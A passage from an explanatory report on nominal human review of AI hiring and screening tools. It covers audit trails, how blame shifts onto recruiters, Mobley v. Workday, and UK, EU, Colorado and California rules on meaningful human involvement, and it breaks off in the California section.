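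Large companies use similar tools for performance reviews. Dellarocas (2026) writes in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* that many managers use AI to polish their accounts of employees. A reprint of his article by the American Association for Physician Leadership gives Citi and JPMorgan as examples, and notes that Boston Consulting Group's assistant reportedly cuts review-writing time by 40%. Dellarocas warns that a polished review can seem more credible than it is. A manager usually knows the employee better than a recruiter knows an applicant, but a review may cover a year of work with no transcript to search.

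No published experiment appears to measure how many mistakes recruiters or managers catch in AI-drafted applicant feedback or performance reviews. Related research has looked at how people feel about the process. *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal* (Pan, Froese and Xue, 2025) used three experiments with 1,002 participants to study employees' satisfaction with appraisals that involve AI.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants viewed an organisation more favourably when a manager reviewed an AI-based rejection. It notes that this doesn't show the reviewed decision was more accurate or fairer. Applicants usually can't see how carefully a manager read their file, so an employer might earn the same goodwill even if the reviewer clicks "accept" after two seconds.

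## Whom does the audit trail blame?

An employer checking how a reviewer handled an application usually has only an audit trail, a record of what the tool produced, who acted on it, when, and with what result. One entry from the worked case might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant | 0917 |
| Tool's output | Turn down |
| Reviewer | J. Morgan |
| Time | 14:32:20 |
| Action | Accepted |

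The entry is good evidence that someone logged in as Morgan accepted this recommendation at 14:32. It doesn't show whether Morgan opened the file, because the system could store 50 entries just like this one if Morgan selected 50 names and accepted them all at once.

The entry also omits most of what determined how well Morgan could do the job.

| Missing from the entry | In the worked case | Who controlled it |
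|---|---|---|
| Length of the queue and the deadline | 1,800 files in 10 hours | The manager who staffed the review |
| How long the file was open | Anything from no time to several minutes | Morgan, within the 10 hours |
| What was on the screen | Perhaps only the words "turn down" | The vendor and whoever set up the tool |
| The work needed to override | Perhaps a 90-second form | The vendor and whoever set up the tool |
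| The score below which the tool recommends rejection | Unknown | Probably the HR department |

An investigator could recover some of this from the full log. If it has 1,800 entries between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m., Morgan averaged 20 seconds on each, and a run of identical timestamps suggests a bulk action. But someone handling a complaint from applicant 0917 will probably look up only that applicant's entry, which doesn't show the other 1,799.

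### How a staffing decision becomes 72 mistakes

Suppose Morgan accepts all 1,800 recommendations without opening a file. The employer later rereads every application and finds 72 people it should have advanced. Because it counts mistakes by reviewer, it attributes all 72 to Morgan.

Patel, a hypothetical reviewer who never misjudges a file, gets the same queue. Patel reads 200 applications properly and overrides the 8 or so wrong recommendations among them. When time runs out, Patel accepts the recommendations on the other 1,600 without reading the applications. The audit trail then has Patel's name on about 64 wrong rejections among those 1,600.

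By this count, a reviewer who did nothing looks only slightly worse than one who did everything the time allowed. The reviewer controlled the gap of 8. The other 64 arose because a manager assigned one reviewer to work that needed nine, and no entry in the log identifies that manager.

Counting mistakes also penalises whoever has the longest queue. A colleague who accepts 300 similar recommendations without reading them would make about 12 mistakes, compared with Morgan's 72, although both were equally careless.

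Morgan's total can even rise because of a decision Morgan had no part in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HR raises the tool's cutoff from 60 points to 70. The tool now recommends rejecting 2,400 people instead of 1,800, and is wrong about 150 of them instead of 72. If Morgan still accepts every recommendation, the log contains 78 more wrong rejections under Morgan's name.

### The moral crumple zone

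*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on "human error" in a headline.

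Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the automatic system handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

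Elish acknowledges that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes. She objects that "human error" usually means a mistake by the operator and seldom one by a designer or manager. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so she isn't arguing against using it.

Some of this fits hiring well. Morgan, like the operators in the control room, lacks information that someone else could have provided. The tool is also easy to defend. If the vendor promised it would be right 96% of the time and it is, an employer investigating applicant 0917 will find that the tool worked as promised and that a person clicked "accept". Elish describes the same problem in aviation, where regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilot can have failed in a crash like Flight 447's.

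Other parts of Elish's account fit less well. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain.

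As with the Therac-25 accidents, a wrong rejection makes no news when it happens, and Morgan gets no signal that one of the unread files belonged to a good applicant. The applicant usually doesn't know Morgan's name, so people outside the company are more likely to blame the software or the employer. If recruiters become moral crumple zones, it probably happens inside the company, where a manager can open the log. Elish bases her argument largely on news coverage and accident reports, which can't show how often recruiters are blamed this way.

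### Responsible for a decision without controlling it

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automatic except for a person who acts as a rubber stamp. He examines self-driving cars, police searches of airline passengers, and the moderation of social media.

In the studies Wagner cites, drivers took about 10 seconds to regain basic control of a self-driving car and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. Many emergencies leave less time. Wagner argues that the law requires a driver partly to reassure the public and partly to make a specific person liable after an accident.

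For police searches, he cites a figure from the EU border agency Frontex that border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He thinks it highly unlikely that officers would have much longer to assess an algorithm's warning, or that they would ignore one. Neither claim is strongly supported, because he infers the first from a figure about a different task and bases the second on conversations with people who know the field.

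Wagner also cites press reports that people who often use automated driving mostly blame other humans for their accidents, and that car companies have sometimes blamed drivers when the software may have been at fault. The companies had an obvious interest in blaming drivers, and an employer investigating its own hiring might have a similar interest in blaming the human reviewer.

Twenty seconds per job application is not much better than 12 seconds per traveller. But unlike Wagner's driver, who is in a moving car, Morgan can stop, ask for more time, or tell a manager that most of the files will go unread. That control gives Morgan some responsibility for keeping quiet. How much responsibility depends on whether the employer would listen or would find someone who clicks through the files faster.

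Wagner worries that rules tend to regulate either people or machines, so a decision that a person rubber-stamps can escape the rules for automated decisions. That gap matters less for discrimination claims in the US, where an employer cannot avoid liability by handing its hiring to someone else.

Policymakers have also begun to worry that employers and governments add a person mainly for show. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to an automated process does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the reasons for having such a right, from more accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants other legal mechanisms that give people more agency, alongside humans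 in the loop or instead of them.

Neither position shows that recruiters take the blame. Elish and Wagner draw their main cases from power stations, cockpits, cars, border posts and social media companies, so the claim about recruiters is an argument by analogy. The arithmetic in the worked case supports the claim that recruiters have limited control, but it doesn't cover what managers do with the log.

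### Moral blame, discipline and legal liability

People can hold Morgan answerable in different ways, and a log that is fair evidence for one purpose may be poor evidence for another.

Moral blame depends on what Morgan could have known and done. If Morgan opened no files, a fair critic would hold Morgan responsible for the 8 or so mistakes that careful reading could have caught, and perhaps for not warning anyone about the rest. The manager who set the deadline deserves more blame if they knew how long a proper reading takes. The vendor may deserve blame too, since the tool made all 72 mistakes.

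Employers discipline workers by their own standards and may treat 72 mistakes as poor performance. The manager who investigates may also have set the deadline, and so have a reason not to look beyond the name in the log. Reviewers can also face contradictory demands. Cigna's monthly speed scorecards, for example, would have made a slow, careful doctor look worse than a fast one. An employer that scored recruiters this way could discipline them for what they missed while reading quickly to keep their scores up.

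Legal liability for discrimination usually falls on the employer. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on race, sex and other grounds, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers over 40. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under either law. Both laws exempt small employers, so the court found it inconceivable that Congress meant to expose individual employees to lawsuits, as summarised in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

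The appeals court also thought there was no need to sue supervisors, because an employer that had paid damages for one employee's discrimination would "quickly correct that employee's erroneous belief" that discrimination was allowed. A recruiter whom applicants can't sue may therefore still face consequences from the employer for a wrong rejection, and the employer can use the log to identify the recruiter.

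That reasoning makes sense when the employee discriminates. If the bias came from the tool and the recruiter had 20 seconds to notice it, correcting the recruiter does not fix the tool. The ruling also covers only two federal laws, and other laws may treat individual employees differently.

### Where Mobley v. Workday stands

The best-known US lawsuit over screening tools is against Workday, a software vendor that neither employs the applicants nor reviews their files. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was turned down for all of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

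In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main federal claims go ahead. The anti-discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Lin reasoned that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. The rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that no person had made the decision. A judge has to assume the allegations are true at that stage, so Lin made no finding about what the software did.

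Lin also explained that Miller didn't protect Workday, because the company is not an individual employee with limited resources and Mobley did not allege that Workday's customers tightly controlled the software. At the hearing, she described an imaginary vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, while the employers who use it don't know that it does. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, she wrote, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. In that scenario, the log would name recruiters who didn't know what the tool was doing.

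Lin rejected other parts of the case, finding that Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday was an employment agency or that it intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. The surviving federal claims rely on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intends it. Such claims compare outcomes across many applicants, so the plaintiffs don't need to identify the recruiter who clicked "accept" on each one.

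In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants can choose to join. More than 15,000 have done so. A ruling in June 2026 let most of the claims under Californian law continue, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Lin had not yet decided whether the applicants could sue as a class, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* described that ruling as the go-ahead for a class action.

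The applicants asked her for that in September 2026. They argue that Workday used the same screening technology across its customers, so a court can decide once, for everyone, whether the technology disadvantaged particular groups. As Duane Morris put it, they are challenging the technology, not the decisions of individual recruiters.

Workday's answer relies heavily on those recruiters. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent. It had already told ITPro that its tools have human oversight "at their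 core".

This looks like a moral crumple zone in that Workday points to the people who use its product. But Workday makes the argument to defeat a group lawsuit, and it doesn't ask the court to hold any recruiter personally liable. The argument may also be correct for many of the jobs, since some recruiters may read every file and others none.

An audit trail could help either side. An entry with a recruiter's name supports Workday's claim that a person decided, but a thousand such entries in an hour would support the applicants' claim that the software did.

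Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000 applicants. They report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If Lin breaks up the group, Workday wants her to dismiss their claims but leave each person free to sue alone, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Individual cases would probably depend much more on who reviewed each application and how.

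Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated or whether the company is liable for their results.

There have been few other lawsuits about employers' screening tools. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*, a translated Reuters report, says experts think many applicants may not know that employers use these tools. Even when applicants sue, a court may never look at the tool. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

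### The case for naming reviewers

Removing names from the log would solve little. Reviewers have a reason to read more carefully when they know someone could trace a careless acceptance to them. This can't achieve much when they have 1,800 files to read in 10 hours, since even a perfect reviewer who picks files at random catches only about 8 of the 72 mistakes. If they had 200 files to read in that time, carelessness could account for every missed mistake, and a named record would be fair evidence of it.

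The threat of punishment can also encourage carelessness. If the employer punishes only wrong rejections, a reviewer may advance everyone whose file they haven't read. Patel would then advance 1,600 unread applicants, 64 of them suitable and 1,536 unsuitable. If the employer punishes only unnecessary interviews, the reviewer's safest choice is to accept every rejection. A record deters carelessness only if the employer judges both kinds of mistake and considers how much time the reviewer had.

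Names also help applicants who contest a decision, because the employer needs to know whom to ask. But after a few months, Morgan is unlikely to remember a file that was open for 20 seconds, so the record has to contain the explanation. The applicant may not need Morgan's name, since a reviewer number would let the employer trace the decision without exposing one recruiter to 1,800 disappointed people.

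Detailed records can reveal a company's choices as well as an employee's. Cigna's internal documents linked denials to individual doctors, but the figures made the company's process look bad, and patients later sued the company. An anonymous total would have made it harder to show how little time each doctor could have spent on each claim.

A record can also protect a reviewer who objected. Suppose Morgan writes to a manager at 9:15 that there is time to read only about 200 of the files properly, and the manager replies that the deadline stands. If the employer stores this exchange with the log, anyone who checks the log can see that the manager knowingly made the decision that led to the 64 mistakes Morgan had no time to find. If the exchange is only in Morgan's inbox, it may be hard to find by the time anyone asks.

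### What a fair record contains

A fair record must show what the reviewer was able to do as well as what they did. In a later editorial on humans in automated decisions, Wagner (2025) and co-authors ask what options people have, what data they can see, whether they have enough time, and what liability their decisions carry. The table applies these questions to applicant 0917, using invented entries.

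| What to record | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Output, score and version of the tool | "Turn down", 58 out of 100, version 3.2 | Whether and how the tool assessed this applicant |
| Cutoff and who set it | 60, head of recruitment | Who decided how strict the tool would be |
| Queue, deadline and who set them | 1,800 files, 10 hours, recruitment manager | How much time the reviewer had |
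| What the reviewer opened, and for how long | Summary for 2 seconds, CV not opened | Whether the reviewer could have noticed a mistake |
| Options on the screen | One click to accept, a form to override | Whether one choice took more work |
| How the reviewer acted | Accepted in a batch of 50 | Whether this was an individual decision |
| Objections and replies | "I can read about 200 of these." "The deadline stands." | Who knew about the problem |
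| Later corrections | File reopened after a complaint | Whether the mistake still affects the applicant |

Software can fill in most of these fields without taking the reviewer's time. The employer can store the cutoff, the deadline and the objections once for the whole queue, but each applicant's record should show them next to the reviewer's name. Otherwise, the person handling a complaint will still find an entry that names only Morgan.

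The first field would help resolve the dispute in Mobley v. Workday over which applicants the software processed. If the employers or Workday had stored the tool's output for every applicant, both sides could check which of the 15,000 it had scored.

The time field needs the most care. An open file isn't proof of reading, and a reviewer who knows the employer checks these times can leave files open during lunch. Employers could also turn the times into another speed target. Very short times are the most informative, because a reviewer can't have assessed a CV they never opened.

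An employer could make the record more accurate by adding "not reviewed" to the available actions. Patel's log would then show 8 overrides, 192 acceptances after reading, and 1,600 files that nobody had examined. Someone senior would have to decide whether to reject those 1,600 people anyway, and the log would record the decision under that person's name. This may be why an employer would resist the change. The employer could also no longer claim that a person reviewed every application, because the log would show that one reviewer had time for only 200.

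## When does the law treat a human review as real?

A regulator could see from Patel's log that Patel examined 200 applications and accepted 1,600 rejections unread. Whether the law treats those 1,600 rejections as human decisions depends on where the employer and the applicants are. UK and EU data protection law gives applicants extra protection when nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision. Colorado's new law presumes that a score influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it, unless the employer proves otherwise. In California and New York City, employers can avoid some duties if a person has enough say in the decision.

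The table compares the tests as they stood in December 2026. A nominal review is one that could not have changed the result.

| Law | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the reviewer must do | Who has to show it | What follows from a nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | Change the outcome | Consider the applicant before the decision takes effect | Employer | The decision counts as solely automated, and safeguards apply |
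| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Change the decision, with the authority and competence to do so | Consider the relevant information | Employer | The decision is lawful only under one of three exceptions |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Understand the tool and disregard or reverse its output | Oversee the tool, but not necessarily check every output | Vendor and employer, each for their own duties | A breach of the oversight duty |
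| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Carry out their own review, with enough time, authority and expertise | Examine substantial information other than the output | Employer | Notices, an explanation and a second review on request |
| California privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Interpret the output and change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information | No presumption against the employer | Notice, access and sometimes opt-out duties |
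| New York City Local Law 144 | Reach a conclusion that the score does not override | Give other factors at least as much weight as the score | No presumption against the employer | A yearly bias audit and notice to candidates |

### The UK's two routes

Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has treated a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement in it. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an employer must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The law does not set a minimum review time per applicant or limit the number of applicants in a reviewer's queue.

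Under the old rules, UK employers could make solely automated decisions with significant effects only in narrow circumstances, such as with the applicant's explicit consent. They now have more freedom, although stricter conditions remain for sensitive information such as health data. They must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it, and ask for a person to intervene.

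To comply, an employer can therefore either admit that software makes the decision and provide these safeguards, or involve a person enough that the decision is no longer solely automated. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* report, published on 31 March 2026, suggests that many employers were doing neither, and were making solely automated decisions without all the safeguards they required.

The ICO gathered this evidence from over 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026. It did not audit or investigate them, so it relied largely on what they chose to share. Employers with something to hide had good reason not to take part, so the finding could understate the problem. So small a group of volunteers also can't show how common the problem is across the country, and the ICO finished collecting evidence before the new rules took effect.

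One example in the ICO's *meaningful human involvement* closely resembles the worked case. A hiring manager receives each candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections rubber-stamped, and therefore solely automated.

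The manager in this example had access to the answers and had received the right training, but that was not enough because the manager used neither. An employer can't rely on a policy that tells recruiters to read everything if the recruiters don't follow it.

The ICO also found that human involvement could vary within one recruitment round. A hiring manager might consider a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while nobody gives an unsuccessful candidate the same attention. The ICO says employers must apply meaningful human involvement consistently to all candidates at the same hiring stage.

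Reading a random sample was a sensible use of 10 hours, but it left 1,600 applicants with a solely automated decision and 200 with a human one. To avoid this split, Patel's employer would have to find the other eight reviewers or treat the whole stage as automated.

The second option, reviewing rejections on request, may take much less time. If 90 of the 1,800 rejected applicants (5%) ask for a person to look again, and each review takes 10 minutes, the employer needs 15 hours. Spending three minutes on each of the 1,800 files before rejection would take 90 hours.

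The cheaper option, reviewing only the 90 applicants who object, also helps fewer people. If those 90 are a random sample, they include only three or four of the 72 applicants whom the tool wrongly recommended rejecting. Qualified applicants might be more likely to object, but even if half of the 72 did, the other 36 would remain rejected.

Still, openly automating a decision has advantages over a nominal human review. Applicants who are told that software made the decision can ask for a person to examine it, while those who are told that a recruiter reviewed their application may see no reason to object. In the ICO's research on public attitudes, people were generally comfortable with automation for tasks such as filtering CVs, though they worried that it could introduce new biases.

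The ICO consulted on updated guidance in 2026, so employers should check its current wording and not rely on the red, amber and green example alone.

### When the EU treats the score as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on consent or a contract must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

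A nominal review is therefore riskier for an employer in the EU than in the UK. A UK employer that discovers its reviewers were rubber-stamping decisions can usually continue if it adds safeguards. An EU employer must also show that an exception applies; otherwise, the automated rejections were unlawful.

Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, a token review is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Morgan, who accepted 1,800 recommendations without opening a file, clearly fails this test. A reviewer who opened each CV for 15 seconds would be harder to judge, because the guidance sets no minimum review time.

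Reviewing the output may not be enough if the reviewer nearly always follows it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculated credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the company could have said it only produced a number, and the lender could have said a person made the decision.

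The case was about credit, so applying it to recruitment is an argument by analogy. But if employers draw strongly on a vendor's "weak match" label, the vendor might be making the automated decision when it produces the label, before a recruiter sees the file.

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper on human involvement in algorithmic decisions, points out that human decisions are not always better or more transparent. It also suggests that automation may be less appropriate where responsible decisions depend on human insight, experience or intuition. On that view, a person is needed more to judge an unusual career than to check for a required licence.

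The EU's AI Act instead classifies most tools for selecting job applicants as high-risk and regulates them even when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that scores applicants' answers and ranks them to determine who gets an interview. It says the tool is high-risk because it will materially influence the decision. Having a recruiter send the invitations presumably wouldn't change that classification.

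Three articles of the Act bear directly on human review:

- Article 12 requires high-risk tools to record events automatically.
- Article 14 requires vendors to design tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output.
- Article 26 requires employers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the tool's logs for at least six months.

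Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but an employer could warn its recruiters about the bias and still give them only 20 seconds per file. The best basis for a complaint about workload is probably the word "support" in Article 26, since a reviewer with no time to read the files has received little support. Regulators and courts have not yet tested this argument for hiring tools, because the duties do not apply until 2 December 2027.

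The logging rules don't require much information about reviewers either. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires the log to identify who checked the results, but it doesn't require this for hiring tools. A hiring log could therefore meet the Act's minimum without recording how long the reviewer had the CV open.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

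Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions in May 2026, replacing a 2024 law that never took effect. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, including hiring decisions. It covers Colorado residents who apply for jobs, as well as people elsewhere when a company doing business in Colorado considers them for an opportunity in the state.

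An employer has duties under Colorado's updated AI law if it uses a tool to "materially influence" a decision. This means that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring applicants. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has no general exception for tools whose outputs a person reviews. The law firm adds that an output will usually be more than a trivial factor, since there would otherwise be little reason to use the tool.

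The state's Department of Law, headed by the Attorney General, adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in his newsletter for recruiters, under the title *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to be a material influence if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence.

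The presumption seems to have become broader as the department revised the rules. One option the department proposed in August applied only when the tool's output was consistent with the final decision, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). The October draft also required a match, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The adopted wording that Staney quotes has no such condition. The change makes little difference to the 1,800 applicants in the worked case, because nearly all of them would receive the decision the tool recommended.

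An employer can't avoid the law by hiding the score and showing recruiters only the shortlist. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says that, under the adopted rules, an output may also have a material influence if the employer uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information people consider. That seems to cover the recruiter in the first section who read the top 50 of 240 applications and never opened the rest.

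The law has a gap for written material. It excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, translate, draft or present information for human review, and it treats communicating a decision as routine. An AI-written interview summary could omit an applicant's best answer and lead a hiring manager to reject them, and still fall outside the law if it contained no score, recommendation or similar inference. A rejection note with an invented reason might also fall outside the law, unless a covered tool had influenced the decision.

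### What counts as evidence of an independent review

Staney lists the evidence an employer can use to rebut the presumption. The employer can show that the person who made the decision independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output. It can also show that this person had expertise in the subject, the authority to conduct the review, and the time reasonably necessary for it. Finally, it can show that it made a decision inconsistent with the output.

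In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

In the worked case, Patel's employer could reasonably argue that the review was real for the 200 files that Patel read for three minutes each. It would have almost no argument for the other 1,600. Patel had the authority and perhaps the expertise to review them, but not the time, and the log would have no record of anyone opening them. The employer's own staffing plan, which allowed 10 hours for 1,800 files, would be evidence against it.

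Colorado's list includes time among the things an employer may have to prove, which is probably the most important difference between its rules and the others. The UK and EU tests only imply that a reviewer needs enough time. According to Staney, recruiters bought these tools to work faster, and Colorado now treats that speed as evidence.

The rules don't specify how many minutes are reasonably necessary. Three minutes might be plenty to check for a nursing licence but far too little to assess a senior engineer. An employer that wants to rely on this evidence will need its own estimate of how long a proper review takes, preferably made before any complaint.

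Evidence that recruiters sometimes override the tool is of limited use in showing that a review was real. If the evidence must concern the applicant who complained, an employer that followed the tool's recommendation to reject that applicant will have none. If overrides in other cases count, an employer might encourage recruiters to make a few for the record, whether or not they correct any mistakes.

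The August option would also have let employers use evidence that the reviewer had recorded a judgement before seeing the tool's output. Such a record would be more convincing than a later statement that the tool had not influenced the reviewer, because the employer could compare the two judgements.

Business groups argued that the test was too broad. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said that "non-de minimis" was a much lower threshold than California's and could disrupt routine business. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, urged the department to narrow the presumption to match the statute and complained that the department had not estimated what the rules would cost businesses.

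The presumption does burden careful employers. The manager in the hiring example interviewed everyone and still has to produce evidence to rebut it. But if applicants or the state had to prove that a review was nominal, they would need records of how much time the recruiters had and what they opened, and only the employer holds those records.

The presumption determines only whether the employer owes applicants notices, explanations and a chance of review, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone or made the wrong decision.

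### A second review within 45 days

When a covered tool influences a rejection, the employer must send the applicant an explanation within 30 days. It must describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and explain how to request more information, correct personal data and ask for a human review. The employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. The employer has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review, according to Staney.

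The statute defines this second review in more detail than the UK or EU laws define theirs. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and training in how to review it. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the tool's output. They also need enough information to understand the tool's purpose and main limitations, the kinds of data it used and the principal factors behind its output.

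For a job application, the primary evidence presumably includes the CV, work samples and interview recordings. A reviewer who reads only the score and an AI-written summary would probably not meet the definition. Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, AI "may not assist" in the second review, so an employer also could not use a chatbot to summarise a 30-minute interview for the reviewer.

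It is harder to prove that a reviewer did not accept the tool's output by default. A high acceptance rate can't show whether the reviewer deferred to the tool or independently agreed with it, so the employer needs a way to test what the reviewer would do when the tool is wrong.

Applicants have a right to correct inaccurate facts, but the statute does not require employers to correct opinions, predictions or scores. If the tool misread an applicant's employment dates, the applicant can ask the employer to fix them. An applicant whose facts are correct but whose score is unreasonably low has to rely on the human review.

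Employers must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The rules allow them to consider the potential harm to the applicant, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility, and whether qualified staff are available (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). An employer that refuses a review on these grounds must justify the refusal with specific evidence.

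An employer with too few recruiters to review 1,800 applications might also have too few to reconsider 90 of them. If the staffing factor let it refuse for that reason, the applicants would have no real human review before or after their rejection. The employer would need specific evidence, which should make refusing harder, and a large company would have a weak case for refusing 15 hours of work spread over 45 days. A small business with one vacancy and no HR department might have a stronger case.

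### Records, fault and enforcement in Colorado

Colorado requires employers to keep, for at least three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied. The EU AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. The Colorado statute suggests keeping version numbers and records of changes to the tool, but does not specifically mention the reviewer's queue, the deadline or the time spent on each file. An employer that kept only the suggested records might satisfy the record-keeping rule but later have no evidence to rebut the presumption.

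If an applicant wins a discrimination case under state law, the court must also decide how much of the fault belongs to the employer and how much to the vendor. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor had intended, marketed or configured it, and the tool materially influenced the decision. This provision does not mention individual recruiters, so it does not support an employer that blames only the person who clicked "accept".

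The law also generally voids contract clauses that protect a vendor or employer from paying for its own part in discrimination. Employers can't defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to a tool or to their compliance with this law.

Vendors must tell employers about a tool's known limitations and explain how to use it, monitor it and, where relevant, conduct a human review. Those instructions could help resolve disputes about who caused a review to be merely nominal. A vendor that told employers to allow three minutes per file would have a better defence than one that advertised 20-second reviews.

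Employers can't avoid their duties by using a recruitment agency, at least under the October draft. Even if the agency's software produces the shortlist, whoever makes the decision keeps the employer's obligations, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

Enforcement is likely to be limited at first. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law's duties, and rejected applicants can't sue under it, although they keep their existing rights under discrimination law. If the Attorney General thinks a violation can be fixed, the employer gets 60 days to fix it before facing legal action. Employers that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period, which ends for all employers at the start of 2030.

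The legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement the law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The department can't inspect many employers' review records with that budget. Crenshaw quotes the department as saying it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He objected that this promise was not binding and gave businesses nothing definite to plan around. The department's statement suggests that the state may leave ordinary rubber-stamping alone, at least initially.

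A court order also delays enforcement. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court, and the Attorney General can't enforce it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request to block it. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If that period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December. The rules become final 20 days after publication.

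### How a reviewer can take an employer outside the rules

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions apply from the same day as Colorado's law, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two laws' thresholds as vastly different. California covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology meets that threshold if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

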